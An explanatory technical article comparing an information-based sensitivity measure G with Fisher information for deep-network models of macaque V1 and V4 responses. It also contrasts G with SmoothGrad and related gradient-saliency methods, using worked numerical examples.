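Azeglio and colleagues applied the method to recordings that Papale and colleagues had made in an awake macaque viewing thousands of natural photographs. The recordings came from V1 and V4, a later visual area. In each area, the researchers selected the 50 most reliable recording channels, each of which can pick up several neurons.

To predict the responses, the researchers took the early layers of InceptionV3, a network already trained to classify photographs, and fitted only a small set of output weights for each channel. On photographs not used for fitting, the predictions had correlations of 0.75 with the V1 responses and 0.71 with the V4 responses. A second model based on ResNet-50 had similar correlations of 0.78 and 0.70. They then added independent Gaussian noise, matching its size to the variation in responses between repeated viewings of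 the same photograph.

The leading eigenvectors of G were small, edge-like patterns in V1 and broader patterns in V4. The leading eigenvectors of F looked like high-frequency noise in both areas.

The researchers measured this by calculating how closely the spaces spanned by the leading eigenvectors aligned, averaged over images. For G, two different models of the same area agreed better than one model fitted to two different areas. For F, one model fitted to two different areas agreed better, so the choice of model affected the eigenvectors more than the choice of brain area did. A second measure, which also took the eigenvalues into account, gave the same result.

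When the researchers replaced the deep network with the simpler On-Off model, which had done best in the tests with human observers, the leading eigenvectors of F became clearer and showed edges. But the correlations with the recordings fell to 0.20 in V1 and 0.13 in V4, so the model missed most of what the neurons were doing.

### How much the test shows

All the diffusion models were trained on the same 100,000 photographs. The difference between two denoised photographs tends to resemble something found in photographs, whatever the neurons encode, so the smooth appearance of G's eigenvectors is weak evidence about the brain. In *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and Guth (2025) construct a metric from the input distribution alone, using a denoiser and no neural responses. Azeglio and colleagues report that a metric of this kind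 can predict human perceptual judgements.

The comparison between areas partly controls for this. The same photographs shaped the estimates for V1 and V4, so they should have raised the agreement between areas as well as between models. The two models of one area still agreed better, which suggests that the recordings made a difference. Some of that difference could be due to location, because the receptive fields in V1 and V4 covered different regions of the image. But location could have raised the agreement within each area for F too, and F's eigenvectors still varied with the model. Estimating G for a deep network with random output weights would show more directly how much structure comes from the photographs alone.

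Shared weights, rather than architecture in general, could also explain the result for F. The V1 and V4 versions of the InceptionV3 model shared about 173,000 fixed weights and differed only in their output weights. The leading eigenvectors of F are combinations of the output gradients, which all pass through the same fixed layers. Two copies of one architecture with different trained weights might agree less.

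For neuroscientists, a pattern that changes with the choice of model is an error, because the model only stands in for the neurons. For someone studying InceptionV3 itself, the high-frequency patterns describe the network's real sensitivity to tiny changes. G would instead be useful there for showing which sensitivities help distinguish the images the network actually receives.

### Using G on a deterministic network

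Without noise, G is infinite wherever the mutual information is infinite, but it grows much more slowly than F as the noise shrinks. Suppose two directions have λs² of 100 and 1, so their values of G are 4.6 and 0.69. Reducing σ by a factor of 1,000 multiplies F by a million but raises the values of G only to 18.4 and 13.8. The order is the same, but the ratio between them falls from 6.7 to 1.3. G therefore hardly separates the well-encoded directions when σ is very small.

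Changing σ can also change the eigenvectors of G, whereas if every unit has equal noise, it only rescales F. In the ripple example, σ = 0.1 makes the ripple almost undetectable. With σ = 0.0001, the ripple is 100 times as large as the noise, and G along y becomes comparable to G along x. If the response is the network's chosen class, F is zero almost everywhere, but G is not, and the average trace of G is finite even without added noise.

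G depends on the input coordinates because the blur has the same size in every direction, and changing the units of one input changes what "the same size" means. For example, if we treat the earlier two-unit layer with F = [8 2; 2 5] as linear and its inputs are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the top eigenvector of G is (1, 0.5), the same as for F. If we then measure the second input in miles instead of kilometres, recompute G and convert the result back, G's top eigenvector becomes (1, 0.83). The same change moves F's top eigenvector to (1, 3.2). G is less sensitive than F to the units in this example, and its trace doesn't change.

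G can be large along a direction even when the network doesn't respond to changes in that direction. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two pixels, with λ = 100, and the pixels are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Changing the second pixel alone never affects the response, so F along it is zero. But G is 0.79 along the second pixel, compared with 3.8 along the first, and its top eigenvector is (1, 0.38). This is correct for a measure of encoding, because the response reduces uncertainty about the second pixel.

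### SmoothGrad and averaging at one scale

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input also reduces the influence of tiny ripples, and it takes much less computation. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced this method for image classifiers. It adds different Gaussian noise to each of several dozen copies of an image, typically with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and averages the gradients of one class's score. The result is a map with one number per pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this average as the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, with more noise giving a more stable but less local result.

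Unlike G, SmoothGrad feeds the noisy image itself to the network, which may not have been trained on anything like it. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists this among the method's known problems. F_t averages the responses to clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so in principle it does not depend on how the network responds to unrealistic inputs.

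SmoothGrad also uses only one noise level, and the choice of level can change which pixel looks most important. Suppose a class score is sin(x₁) + 0.3 sin(10x₂), and both inputs are zero. The gradient is (1, 3). Averaging the gradient over noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives (0.995, 1.82), which still ranks x₂ first. With standard deviation 0.2, the average is (0.98, 0.41), which ranks x₁ first. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains this as the effect of a band-pass filter. Taking the gradient amplifies rapid oscillations and averaging over noise suppresses them, so each noise level favours oscillations of a particular frequency.

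Another drawback of averaging signed gradients is that slopes of opposite sign cancel. The variant SmoothGrad-Squared avoids this by squaring each gradient before averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found a large difference between the two methods. They replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with the average colour, trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy could fall simply because the altered images look unfamiliar. With 90% of pixels replaced at random, an existing ImageNet network had an accuracy of 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images.

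On all three datasets, removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random, while squaring a single gradient helped only slightly. The test has a limit similar to G's, since it measures whether the removed pixels contained information that a new network could use, not whether the original network used them.

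But squaring brings back the ripple problem, because the average squared slope of a rapid ripple stays high no matter how much noise one adds. Mehrpanah and colleagues also apply their band-pass formula to squared gradients, but it fails for these ripples. G avoids both problems because it blurs the response distribution before taking derivatives, which removes ripples smaller than the blur, and squares the derivatives before averaging over inputs, so opposite slopes don't cancel.

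Mehrpanah and colleagues also propose averaging squared-gradient maps over many noise levels, which removes the need to choose one level but requires choosing how much weight each gets. They chose equal weights between 0 and 1 for simplicity. In G, the requirement that the same rule apply at every scale fixes the weights, and the identity with mutual information holds only for those weights. Averaging over noise levels doesn't remove the dependence on input coordinates either. According to *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), SmoothGrad inherits any sensitivity to input transformations that the underlying method has.
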